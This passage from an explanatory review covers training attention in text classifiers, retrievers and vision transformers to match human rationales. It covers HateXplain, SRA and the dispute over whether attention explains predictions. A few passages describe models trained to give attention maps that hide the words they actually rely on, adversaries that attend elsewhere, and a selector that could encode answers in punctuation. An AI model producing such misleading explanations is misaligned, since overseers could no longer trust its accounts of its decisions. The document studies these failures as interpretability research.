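The KL penalty helped on e-SNLI and restaurant reviews but did little on hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. On the two classification datasets, agreement converged to the rule's own level, 0.655 for restaurant reviews and 0.522 for hate speech. For these datasets, the rule also weights words by how often annotators highlighted them, so it depends partly on human labels. The entropy penalty improved agreement at low strength but concentrated attention too narrowly at higher strength. In one e-SNLI example, it left attention on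 only "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other, and at that strength the classification score had dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793.

Depth mattered more than the choice of penalty. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of recurrent layers from one to three and then five, classification improved but agreement with people fell, whichever penalty they used. They attribute this to the deeper layers keeping what is useful for the answer and suppressing what distinguishes one word from another, which leaves attention with less information for telling words apart. Mixing information across words is also a problem for faithfulness, because a large weight on "rug" may bring in information from most of the sentence.

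They conclude that it is still doubtful whether attention in deep transformers can be plausible. Their preliminary experiments with models like BERT found no layer or head that looked promising.

### Mixed results in transformers

The HateXplain experiments support this doubt. To build the dataset, Mathew and colleagues chose 253 online workers after a pilot study. Three workers labeled each post, and two or three highlighted the words that justified a label of hateful or offensive, about 5.5 words per post on average. Mathew and colleagues then trained attention on these highlights in a recurrent network and in BERT, using cross-entropy with a penalty weight of 100. BERT classifies a text from the final vector of a special token added to the start, so they supervised this token's attention in the last layer.

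| Network | Source of highlights | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, unsupervised | Attention | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, supervised | Attention | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, unsupervised | Attention | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, supervised | Attention | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, supervised | LIME | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

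In the recurrent network, supervision made attention much more plausible but no more faithful. In BERT, supervision worsened all four scores, although accuracy rose slightly, from 69.0% to 69.8%. LIME scored better than the supervised BERT's own attention on these four measures, though its IOU F1 was slightly lower (0.112 against 0.120). Even allowing for LIME's likely advantage on deletion tests, this weakens the claim that supervised attention removes the need for a separate explanation method. Mathew and colleagues chose the penalty weight by classification performance, so a weight chosen for explanation quality might have produced better explanations.

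The effect on transformers remains hard to predict. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, to recognise biased sentences in the news. They supervised the last layer's attention with words that experts had highlighted. With this supervision, agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.523 to 0.476 for the smaller BERT and from 0.554 to 0.487 for the larger one. For the two sizes of RoBERTa, it rose from 0.492 to 0.575 and from 0.470 to 0.512.

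The form of the penalty may be partly to blame. It rescales the attention weights so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest 0, then takes the squared error from the experts' labels, which are 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest. Experts marked fewer than two tokens in a typical sentence of 31, so most labels are 0. A sharp spike on one wrong token therefore gets a lower penalty than an even spread, because it pushes nearly all the other rescaled weights towards 0.

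Chen and colleagues also tested which heads contributed to the prediction. They masked the biased words, restored the original outputs of up to 30 heads, and measured how much of the prediction returned. Supervision increased this recovery in the smaller RoBERTa but not in the larger models, and greater agreement with experts was not consistently associated with greater recovery.

### Supervising one head of BERT

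Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), trains one of BERT's 144 attention heads, head 7 in layer 8, to match a mask with a 1 for each word that at least half of the annotators highlighted and a 0 for every other word. The penalty is the squared error between this mask and the head's attention from the special token, averaged over the text and multiplied by a weight α.

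They trained on HateXplain in English and on HateBRXplain, which has 7,000 Portuguese comments, half of them offensive and annotated with highlights.

| α | English: classification F1 | English: IOU F1 | English: token F1 | Portuguese: classification F1 | Portuguese: IOU F1 | Portuguese: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.916 | 0.387 | 0.574 |
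| 1 | 0.685 | 0.503 | 0.619 | 0.916 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.906 | 0.691 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.905 | 0.751 | 0.771 |

In English, overlap with the annotators' highlights rose thirtyfold, while classification performance barely changed. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that SRA's explanations are both more faithful and closer to human ones.

The thirtyfold rise starts from a very low base, because without supervision this head's attention had a slightly negative correlation with the highlights (−0.084). The unsupervised last-layer attention in HateXplain is a fairer baseline, since nobody would have chosen this head as an explanation. Against that baseline, SRA at α = 10 raised IOU F1 from 0.130 to 0.539 and token F1 from 0.497 to 0.651. AUPRC, which needs no cut-off for what counts as highlighted, fell slightly, from 0.778 to 0.753.

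About 94% of the words SRA highlights are ones the annotators marked, but it misses roughly two in five of the marked words. The mask probably contributes to these misses, because its values add up to the number of marked words while the attention weights add up to one. In a 25-token post with five marked words, the total squared error is 4.64 if attention is even over the whole post, 4.00 if it is all on one marked word, and 3.20 if it is even over all five. Focusing on a single marked word achieves 44% of the possible improvement over even attention across the post. If the target were 0.2 on each marked word, the same focus would give an error of 0.80, much worse than the 0.16 for attention spread evenly over the whole post.

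A small penalty was also enough to change the head's attention. At α = 0.05, the difference between even attention and the best possible attention in that example adds only about 0.003 to the loss, yet IOU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.397. The classification loss evidently opposed the change only weakly.

### Did the explanations become more faithful?

Eilertsen and colleagues report faithfulness only at α = 10, next to figures that Mathew and colleagues had published for ordinary BERT attention.

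| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, unsupervised attention | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| SRA, α = 10 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The negative sufficiency means the classifier was slightly more confident when it saw only the highlighted words. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the text no longer distracted it. A sceptic can point out that comprehensiveness did not improve, despite the large rise in agreement with people. Words that annotators highlight in hateful posts are often strong signs of hate, so many classifiers would be confident from those words alone. Sufficiency can then improve because the highlights contain more of these words, whether or not the head's weights affected the answer.

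The comparison is inconclusive because the two BERTs differ in more than supervision. They come from separate training runs, and their attention is taken from different layers. They behave differently even without supervision. On a fairness score for telling toxic posts from harmless ones that mention the same group, the BERT in HateXplain scored 0.762 and SRA's BERT scored 0.717 at α = 0. A gap of 0.03 in comprehensiveness could easily come from similar differences. Knowing the faithfulness of head 7 at α = 0 would help most.

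Eilertsen and colleagues also repeated the training with each of the 12 heads in layer 8. IOU F1 was between 0.528 and 0.551 every time, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. But if any head can learn the same map with little change in accuracy, readers can't tell from the map which heads the answer relied on.

One of their examples shows that a model can produce a convincing attention map and still give the wrong answer. A post compares letting refugees into a country with letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech and marked "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". The unsupervised head scattered its attention over neutral words, while SRA focused on the words in the comparison. A reader would probably assume that the SRA model had recognised the post as hate speech, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 60% and "hate speech"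 only 39%. The unsupervised model was further off, giving "hate speech" 7%.

Other examples show that the maps aren't always easy to interpret. For a Portuguese comment saying that only a woman could drive like that, SRA put its largest weights on the words for "like that" (0.277 and 0.215) and 0.113 on "woman", which makes sense as a sign of the stereotype. For a comment saying that foreigners only come to cause trouble and should go back to their country, the largest weights fell on "these", "should" and "only". Eilertsen and colleagues see these words as the parts that build an argument for exclusion, but few readers would find the list informative without that commentary.

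The Portuguese results also allow a comparison with separate explanation methods. *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) applied LIME and SHAP (which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction) to several classifiers, including BERTimbau, the Portuguese version of BERT that SRA also uses.

| Explanation of BERTimbau | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
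|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.586 | 0.670 | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| SHAP | 0.660 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.022 |
| SRA, α = 10 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

SRA agreed better with people and had better sufficiency than the separate explanation methods, but its comprehensiveness was about half as high. These are averages over five runs, and the results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.114 for comprehensiveness. Eilertsen and colleagues prefer SRA partly because a separate method may not reflect the model's decision process. By the comprehensiveness measure, though, the words those methods found mattered far more to the prediction.

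### Aligning a search system with its evidence

Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, apply the same idea with forward KL to a retriever, a model that finds passages for a language model to use in its answers. The retriever turns the question and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. This can favour passages that are on the right topic but don't answer the question. For example, a question about a clinical trial report might ask whether a programme called Tar Wars improves people's knowledge about tobacco. The retriever should find the passage reporting that participants retained their knowledge for four months, not one that only describes the programme.

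The target covers the evidence that experts marked and weights each word by its part of speech. Before rescaling, nouns and verbs get 1.0, adjectives 0.9, prepositions 0.3 and articles 0.2. This keeps "of" from counting as much as "enjoy", as it would in an even target. The KL term moves the special token's attention in the last layer, averaged over heads, closer to this target.

| Penalty weight | Recall@1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
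|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL term | 0.202 | 0.524 | 0.106 | 0.207 |
| 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.529 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.528 | 0.111 | 0.094 |

Recall@1 is the average share of a question's relevant passages that the retriever ranks first. It fell by about 13% at the higher penalty weight, which is not negligible. The paper's main retrieval gains come from training on more misleading passages, which raised Recall@1 from 0.125 to 0.202 before the KL term was added.

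Vargas and colleagues say the fall in sufficiency supports the idea that human rationales make attention more faithful. The score fell by more than half, a larger change than in any of the hate speech comparisons. But comprehensiveness and agreement with the marked evidence hardly changed, so the improvement is hard to attribute to attention shifting onto that evidence. All the results come from a single random seed.

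The lack of movement may have a simple technical cause. In the paper's formulas, the averaged attention weights, which already come from a softmax, go through softmax again. Since those weights lie between 0 and 1, the second softmax can make one token's value at most about 2.7 times another's. In a passage of 128 tokens, even a token that receives all the attention gets only 2.1% of the distribution that the penalty compares with the target. If the code follows the formulas, no attention map could come close to matching the experts' evidence, and the better sufficiency score must have some other cause.

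## The view that attention can be trained without changing what the decision rests on

Sceptics accept that a divergence penalty moves attention onto words that people find convincing, but object that a network can satisfy the penalty and still base its decisions on something else. The objection comes from a 2019 dispute about unsupervised attention, so much of the evidence for it concerns models trained without such a penalty.

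### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, named two properties that attention should have if it explains predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both on recurrent networks for text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

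For the first property, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output when they left out each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention correlated with gradients at 0.37 and with the leave-one-out measure at about 0.30. When they replaced the recurrent layer with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect the recurrent layer lowers the correlation because it mixes words together before attention weights them.

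They concede that irrelevant words could add noise to these rankings. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and the leave-one-out measure, which was generally much higher.

For the second property, they froze each trained network and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of about 0.69. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered ones "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

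One exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in those records are very strong evidence of the diagnosis.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but not their altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network uses one set of parameters to compute the weights for every text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a two-class classifier reduces them to a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other weighting gives the same number. A better counterexample would be a trained network that attends differently across a whole dataset and still makes the same predictions.

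They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They retrained each network with the same fixed weight on every token. If it does as well as before, it did not need attention, and its attention weights can't explain much.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight more copies from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. Altered weights are only surprising if they differ from the original by more than this.
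- **A guided network.** They fixed one network's attention weights inside a simpler network that processes each word without its context. Weights that mark informative words should help the simpler network.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words.

The adversary's loss for each text is

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

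where b is the original network and a the adversary. TVD, the total variation distance, is the difference between their predicted probabilities when there are two classes. It holds the predictions in place, while the second term rewards attention that moves away from the original.

The second term is the reverse KL supervision penalty with its sign reversed and the original attention α_b in place of the target p. The adversary's loss therefore raises the score of a position that is more overweighted than average, whereas supervision lowers it, so small departures from the original attention tend to grow. The reward is largest for moving attention to words that had almost no weight in the original attention. Moving all the attention to a word with an original weight of 0.1 gives a KL of 2.3, but moving it to a word with a weight of 0.001 gives 6.9.

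The table shows F1 for the original network, the network with equal weights, and two adversaries. The moderate adversary is the best-performing one with an average JSD of at least 0.4. The extreme one uses λ = 0.01. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Original | Equal weights | Moderate adversary | Its JSD | Extreme adversary | Its JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.643 | 0.693 |
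| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.693 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.821 | 0.624 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.885 | 0.691 |

The moderate adversaries are about as accurate as the originals. Adversaries whose attention barely overlaps with the original are clearly less accurate on the hospital records but only slightly less accurate on film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this as support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they found it harder to manipulate with a trained network than the search through individual texts had suggested.

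They put more emphasis on the guided network. These are its F1 scores with four sources of weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

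The simple network does better with the original network's weights than with weights it learns itself, so the original weights mark informative words. The adversary's weights do badly except on anaemia, where they stayed closer to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures a real relationship between words and labels that the adversary's attention does not.

The same figures also support the sceptics. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, much worse than with equal weights. The adversary must therefore have attended to words that reveal little on their own. It still classified the reviews correctly from the vectors at those positions, so those vectors must have contained information from elsewhere in the review.

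It is unclear how far this result generalises. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and inference, but could not make its attention differ from the original network's. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary that has to repeat the original network's mistakes will tend to learn similar patterns and therefore similar attention. It adds that a high JSD doesn't show whether the new weights are misleading or another good explanation.

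### What the dispute implies for supervised attention

Experiments with adversarial models show that training can change attention a lot while barely changing predictions. Supervision trains attention towards chosen words, but its loss also doesn't check which words the prediction depends on. A network could therefore learn to match the annotators' highlights without changing what its predictions depend on. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give little attention to words that they still used.

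But adversarial training rewards a network for moving attention away from the evidence, whereas human targets usually point to it. Supervision with human targets therefore puts less pressure on the network to bypass its attention, and Zhong and colleagues report a case in which supervision did make attention faithful. The adversarial results are evidence that a network can bypass its attention, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens under a human target.

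Two of the four tests also become less informative under supervision. The penalty pulls every copy of a network towards the same target, so stable attention across random seeds is no longer evidence that the weights matter. In the guided network test, the simple network would probably do well with supervised weights even if the supervised network ignored the words that annotators highlight, because those words are useful to almost any classifier. The test with equal weights remains useful because it can show that the network never needed attention for the task.

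### How a decision can bypass the supervised weights

Suppose a text has two tokens with values x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. An earlier layer adds the first to the second, so the vector at position 2 is h₂ = x₁ + x₂ = 3. The network puts all its attention on position 2, so its output is 3. An annotator has marked token 2, so the target is (0, 1). The attention matches the target exactly, and the penalty is zero.

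Removing a token here means setting its value to zero. Removing token 2 leaves the output at 3, and removing token 1 changes it to 0. The decision rests entirely on token 1, which has no attention. More training with the penalty would not correct this, because the penalty is already at its minimum.

Real networks mix tokens extensively, though less neatly. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. A large last-layer attention weight on "respect" may therefore bring in mostly information from other words.

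In the last two layers, the token at a position was still the largest single contributor to that position's vector about 70% of the time, and much of the rest came from nearby words. So attention may often point to roughly the right part of a text even when it doesn't identify the right word.

Images give a more direct test, because researchers can apply a perfect mask. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports results for classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the backgrounds matched the type of bird. The hardest test images had waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Accuracy on the hardest group was 97.2% with a ground-truth mask of the bird applied to the input, and 84.0% with the same kind of mask applied to the network's final features. The second network took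 its features only from positions on the bird, as a perfect attention map would, but those features already contained information about the background.

#### Many weightings with the same output

Long texts, as well as mixing, leave attention free to vary. Brunner and colleagues also proved that, in a long text, infinitely many attention distributions give exactly the same output from a head, even when its value vectors stay fixed.

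An attention head's output is aT, where a is its list of n attention weights and T has one row per token. In BERT, each head works in 64 dimensions, so T has rank at most 64. If the weights change by d, the output stays the same when dT = 0, and the weights still sum to one when the entries of d sum to zero. Together these are at most 65 independent conditions on the n entries of d, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

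The task loss has no gradient in these directions, but the supervision penalty generally does, so the penalty can move attention towards the target without changing the head's output. There may be little room for this movement, especially when attention is concentrated. If a head puts all its weight on one token, another distribution can give the same output only if that token's row in T is a weighted average of the other rows. Supervision that produces sharp attention on a short rationale may therefore leave less room to move attention without changing the output.

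Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the attention that has no effect and studying the remainder, which they call effective attention. Effective attention can include negative values, so developers could not put it directly into a KL penalty.

#### Other heads and residual connections

A decision can also depend on heads that the penalty doesn't cover. In the two-token example, suppose there is no mixing, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0. A supervised head puts all its attention on position 2 and outputs 0, while an unsupervised head puts all its attention on position 1 and outputs 3. The penalty is again zero, but the network adds the two outputs, so the result is again 3 and comes entirely from token 1. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised one of BERT's 144 heads, so the decision could still depend on the other 143.

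Residual connections are a third route. A transformer adds each attention layer's output to the vector already at each position, so information that a position gathered in an earlier layer can reach the classifier regardless of the supervised weights. If the vector at the classifying position already contains the 3, it still contains the 3 after a supervised head adds 0 to it.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) measured how much of a layer's output at a position comes from other positions. For BERT, the share was 97.1% based on attention weights alone, but 18.8% after accounting for the size of the vectors, the residual connection and the normalization step that follows it. For RoBERTa, it fell from 95.8% to 16.2%.

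This can be consistent with the heavy mixing that Brunner and colleagues found, because small amounts add up across layers. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of what it received, only about 8% of the original would remain at the end. That is close to Brunner and colleagues' 10.7%, although the two studies measure contributions differently. Kobayashi and colleagues' percentages are averages over all tokens in models before fine-tuning, and the special token that BERT uses for classification may depend more on attention in the last layer.

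In larger language models, attention can look almost the same whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a certain word and compared its attention when it obeyed and when it didn't. When the word was most tempting, its mention in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention in successes and 1.1% in failures, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still differ. But a developer who supervised only this average would have little reason to expect the model to obey more often.

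### Letting the classifier see only the selected input

In 2020, the two sides of the dispute wrote a paper together. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, agree that it is misleading to show attention over mixed vectors as a heatmap of the original words. Their solution, called FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the full texts and score each token, for example by its attention.
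2. Keep the tokens with the highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Train a separate classifier that receives only the tokens that remain.

The scores in the first step don't need to be faithful, because the second classifier can't use a word it never received. Given 30% of the text, it scored an F1 of 0.94 on film reviews, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read everything. The drop was larger on the short sentences of SST, where keeping 20% of the text lowered F1 from 0.90 to 0.81.

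Researchers can also train the selection step on human highlights. Jain and colleagues found that this helped slightly on clinical trial abstracts and not at all on a question-answering dataset. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) reports a larger effect on the choice of evidence. Its model checks a claim against each sentence of a document separately, then bases its answer on the sentence that makes it most confident. Training on human rationales raised agreement with the annotated evidence from 79.7 to 91.9 F1, while accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.7%.

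In this model, the selected sentence is the only part of the document the answer depends on, so this pattern shows that supervision changed the evidence used. With ordinary attention, it would show only that the highlights had become more plausible. But the model also reads the claim. Its F1 was 90.7 on the ordinary test set and 67.8 on a test set designed so that the claim's wording alone doesn't indicate the answer. The model had apparently learned to rely partly on how people phrase true and false claims, and looking at the selected sentence can't show this.

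A divergence penalty is well suited to models that select parts of the input before classifying it. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) trains a selector that gives each word or image patch a probability of being kept, and replaces everything the selector drops with zeros before the classifier sees it. A forward KL term for each word pulls the small model's selection probabilities towards those of a larger model. Human highlights could serve as the target instead. They are already yes-or-no labels, so they would not need to be spread into a single distribution.

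For images, Aniraj and colleagues apply the mask inside a second transformer. They set the score between any two patches to minus infinity if either lies outside the selected region, so softmax gives that pair a weight of exactly zero in every layer. On photographs of 200 bird species with misleading backgrounds, this gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for masking the final features. Accuracy was still 85.7% with a soft mask instead of an all-or-nothing one, so most of the gain came from masking early.

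These architectures have their own weakness, because the selector still has access to the whole input. Suppose it keeps only a comma from each post it classifies as hateful and only a full stop from each post it classifies as harmless. The classifier could learn this code and be right every time. The explanation would be faithful to the classifier, which used only the punctuation mark, but useless to anyone who wanted to know why the system flagged a post. Aniraj and colleagues warn that selectors trained only on classification can encode the answer this way. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't explain why it selected a passage either.

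Human supervision can help here, because a selector that has to match annotators' highlights can't choose arbitrary punctuation. In these models, the architecture guarantees that the classifier uses only the selection, and the penalty makes the selection sensible. The supervised BERT classifiers and vision-language models described earlier lack this guarantee, because information can still reach the decision through every bypass route. Strout and colleagues' film review network comes closer because it encodes each sentence separately, but its soft weights still let every sentence contribute a little. Developers who want the full guarantee have to change the model, and the classifier may then lose context it needs, such as the sentence that shows who "she" is.

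### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that alternative weights don't discredit the original ones, because attention offers an explanation, not necessarily the only one. A bad review may contain several damning phrases, each enough to justify a negative label. If two attention maps highlight different phrases and lead to the same prediction, both could be right. Jain and Wallace partly concede this, though they would prefer a model to highlight all the evidence.

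This argument works when the text itself contains repeated evidence, but not when the network has copied evidence from one position to another. Removing the highlighted words doesn't always distinguish the two cases. If a review has two damning phrases, the prediction may survive the removal of either, just as the toy network's output survives the removal of token 2. Keeping only the highlighted words is more informative. One damning phrase should still produce a negative prediction, whereas token 2 alone produces an output of 0. The argument applies to a supervised attention map, in any architecture, if the highlighted words alone are enough to produce the prediction. It doesn't apply to the map in the toy case, or to the adversary's weights on IMDb, which highlighted words that were of little use without their context.

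Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that some definitions require an explanation only to be plausible. Under these definitions, the bypass routes don't matter in any model, because an explanation doesn't have to reflect what the decision rested on.

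## When trained attention tracks what the model relies on

Some researchers expect supervision to make attention faithful only under certain conditions. Their main evidence is an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, who applied the same penalty to the same kind of network on two text datasets. The trained attention highlighted the words the network relied on in one dataset but mostly missed them in the other, even though human judges found it convincing there.

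### Sentiment between two parties

The network receives a sentence with two marked spans, a source and a target, and predicts how the source feels about the target or affects it. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the source is "Socialized medicine", the target is "Medicare" and the rationale is "hurt". "Too expensive" is also negative, but it doesn't concern Medicare, so the network has to find the words that connect the source to the target.

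The Good-For Bad-For corpus (GFBF) labels whether one thing helps or harms another and has about 700 relations for training. The Multi-Perspective Question Answering corpus (MPQA) labels positive, neutral and negative attitudes and has about 2,450. Rationales average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA.

The classifier is a recurrent network with a single attention layer. Each word's score depends on its vector, on a summary of the whole sentence, and on the word's distance from the source and the target. Special vectors replace the words of the source and target, so the network can't learn which names tend to attract praise.

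As in the "I respect my collaborator" example, the target is spread evenly over the rationale and the penalty is forward KL. Zhong and colleagues set λ to 0.3, the first value they tried. When only a fraction γ of the relations had rationales, they divided the penalty on those relations by γ. With 100 rationales in GFBF, γ is about 0.13, so each annotated relation has an effective λ of about 2.3. The penalty's average weight over all relations is still 0.3, but it is concentrated on fewer sentences.

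When the network only had to classify a relation already known to exist, attention supervision raised accuracy from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. When it also had to detect whether there was a relation, F-scores rose by about five points on both datasets. Training the network to predict the rationale as a second output helped less, with accuracies of 85.1% on GFBF and 63.0% on MPQA, although Zhong and colleagues tuned that method more carefully.

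### Probes-needed and mass-needed

To find out which word the network relied on, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word. The most influential word is the one whose replacement lowers the network's confidence in its original prediction the most. They then asked how hard it would be to find this word by checking words in order of attention, from the largest weight down:

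probes-needed = 1 + the number of words with more attention than the most influential word

mass-needed = the total attention on those words

If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is the most influential, probes-needed is 3 and mass-needed is 0.8. Lower is better for both. On GFBF, the number of probes needed to reach the annotators' rationale also served as a measure of plausibility.

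| GFBF attention | Probes to rationale | Probes to most influential word, correct predictions | Same, wrong predictions | Mass-needed, correct predictions | Same, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 8.00 | 8.46 | 8.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 100 rationales | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| All rationales | 1.55 | 2.02 | 2.68 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

After training, the most influential word usually ranked first or second in attention. For correct predictions, training on 100 rationales produced nearly the whole effect. The most influential word also ranked near the top when the prediction was wrong, when readers most need to know what misled the network.

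Zhong and colleagues also conclude that unsupervised attention was systematically wrong, because its mass-needed was above the 0.5 they expect from chance. But 0.5 is the chance level only when attention is nearly flat. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence has half the weight of the word ranked above it. A word picked at random then has an average mass-needed of 0.90, because the few words at the top hold almost all the attention. Judging by probes-needed, unsupervised attention appears to have been better than chance. The six GFBF sentences in the paper's appendix average 23 words, and a random search through 23 words takes 12 probes on average, compared with the network's 8. The improvement from supervision is large whether or not unsupervised attention was better than chance.

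### Why the same penalty failed on MPQA

MPQA rationales are too long for a single rationale word to serve as the standard of plausibility, so Zhong and colleagues asked online workers to compare attention maps. They used 200 examples that both networks had classified correctly with confidence above 0.5. In about 700 judgements, workers preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the untrained attention 18.0% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Calling a map sensible was not a demanding standard, since workers did so for 93.3% of the trained maps and 87.9% of the untrained ones.

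However, finding the most influential word took 16.98 probes and 0.688 of the attention. The attention figure is above the supposed chance level of 0.5, but that proves little for the reason just given. The probe count is stronger evidence that the trained attention was probably no better than chance at locating the most influential word. A random search takes 17 probes on average in a 33-word sentence, and six of the seven different MPQA sentences in the appendix are shorter than that. There is no matching figure for untrained attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether supervision helped, did harm or made no difference.

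Zhong and colleagues suspect that the long rationales are the cause. In one sentence, annotators marked "dissatisfaction over" as China's attitude to the Taiwan issue. A target that spreads attention evenly across the marked words puts half of it on "over", which the network may not need. Zhong and colleagues recommend marking only the smallest set of words that determines the label. The HateXplain result for a recurrent network fits this explanation, since the highlights there were also long and supervision made attention more plausible but no more faithful.

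But redundant words inside the rationale can't directly account for 17 probes. If attention covered a five-word rationale that included the most influential word, a reader would find that word within five probes. So in many sentences, either attention didn't cover the rationale or the network relied most on a word outside it. Noisy targets might have caused either problem indirectly, by making it harder to learn where to attend. Zhong and colleagues didn't test their explanation by shortening the MPQA rationales or padding the GFBF ones. The two corpora also differ in difficulty, sentence length and how directly people express the relation.

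They also doubt that attention can be faithful in tasks that depend on syntax. A weighted sum can show which words matter, but it loses information about how they combine, such as who did what to whom. They expect their method to work best when the hard part of a task is finding a few decisive words.

### What masking words can show

The GFBF result depends on masking, which can create unnatural inputs. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises the same problem about the deletion scores. It is less of a problem for Zhong and colleagues' network, because they replaced a random 6% of words with the unknown-word marker during training. A sentence with one masked word therefore resembled the training data, unlike a text with half its words deleted.

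Developers can also optimise removal-based scores by exploiting the fact that training on ordinary texts puts little constraint on what a model does with masked ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates ways to do this.

One remedy is to train on masked inputs as well. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained an image classifier on whole pictures and on pictures in which noise replaced everything outside a mask learned without a human target. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the classifier's accuracy was 69.8% on whole pictures and 68.0% on masked ones. Because the classifier has learned to handle masked pictures, a change in its answer is better evidence that the hidden region mattered. Formby and colleagues suggest treating any disagreement between the two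 predictions as a sign that the classifier used something outside the mask.

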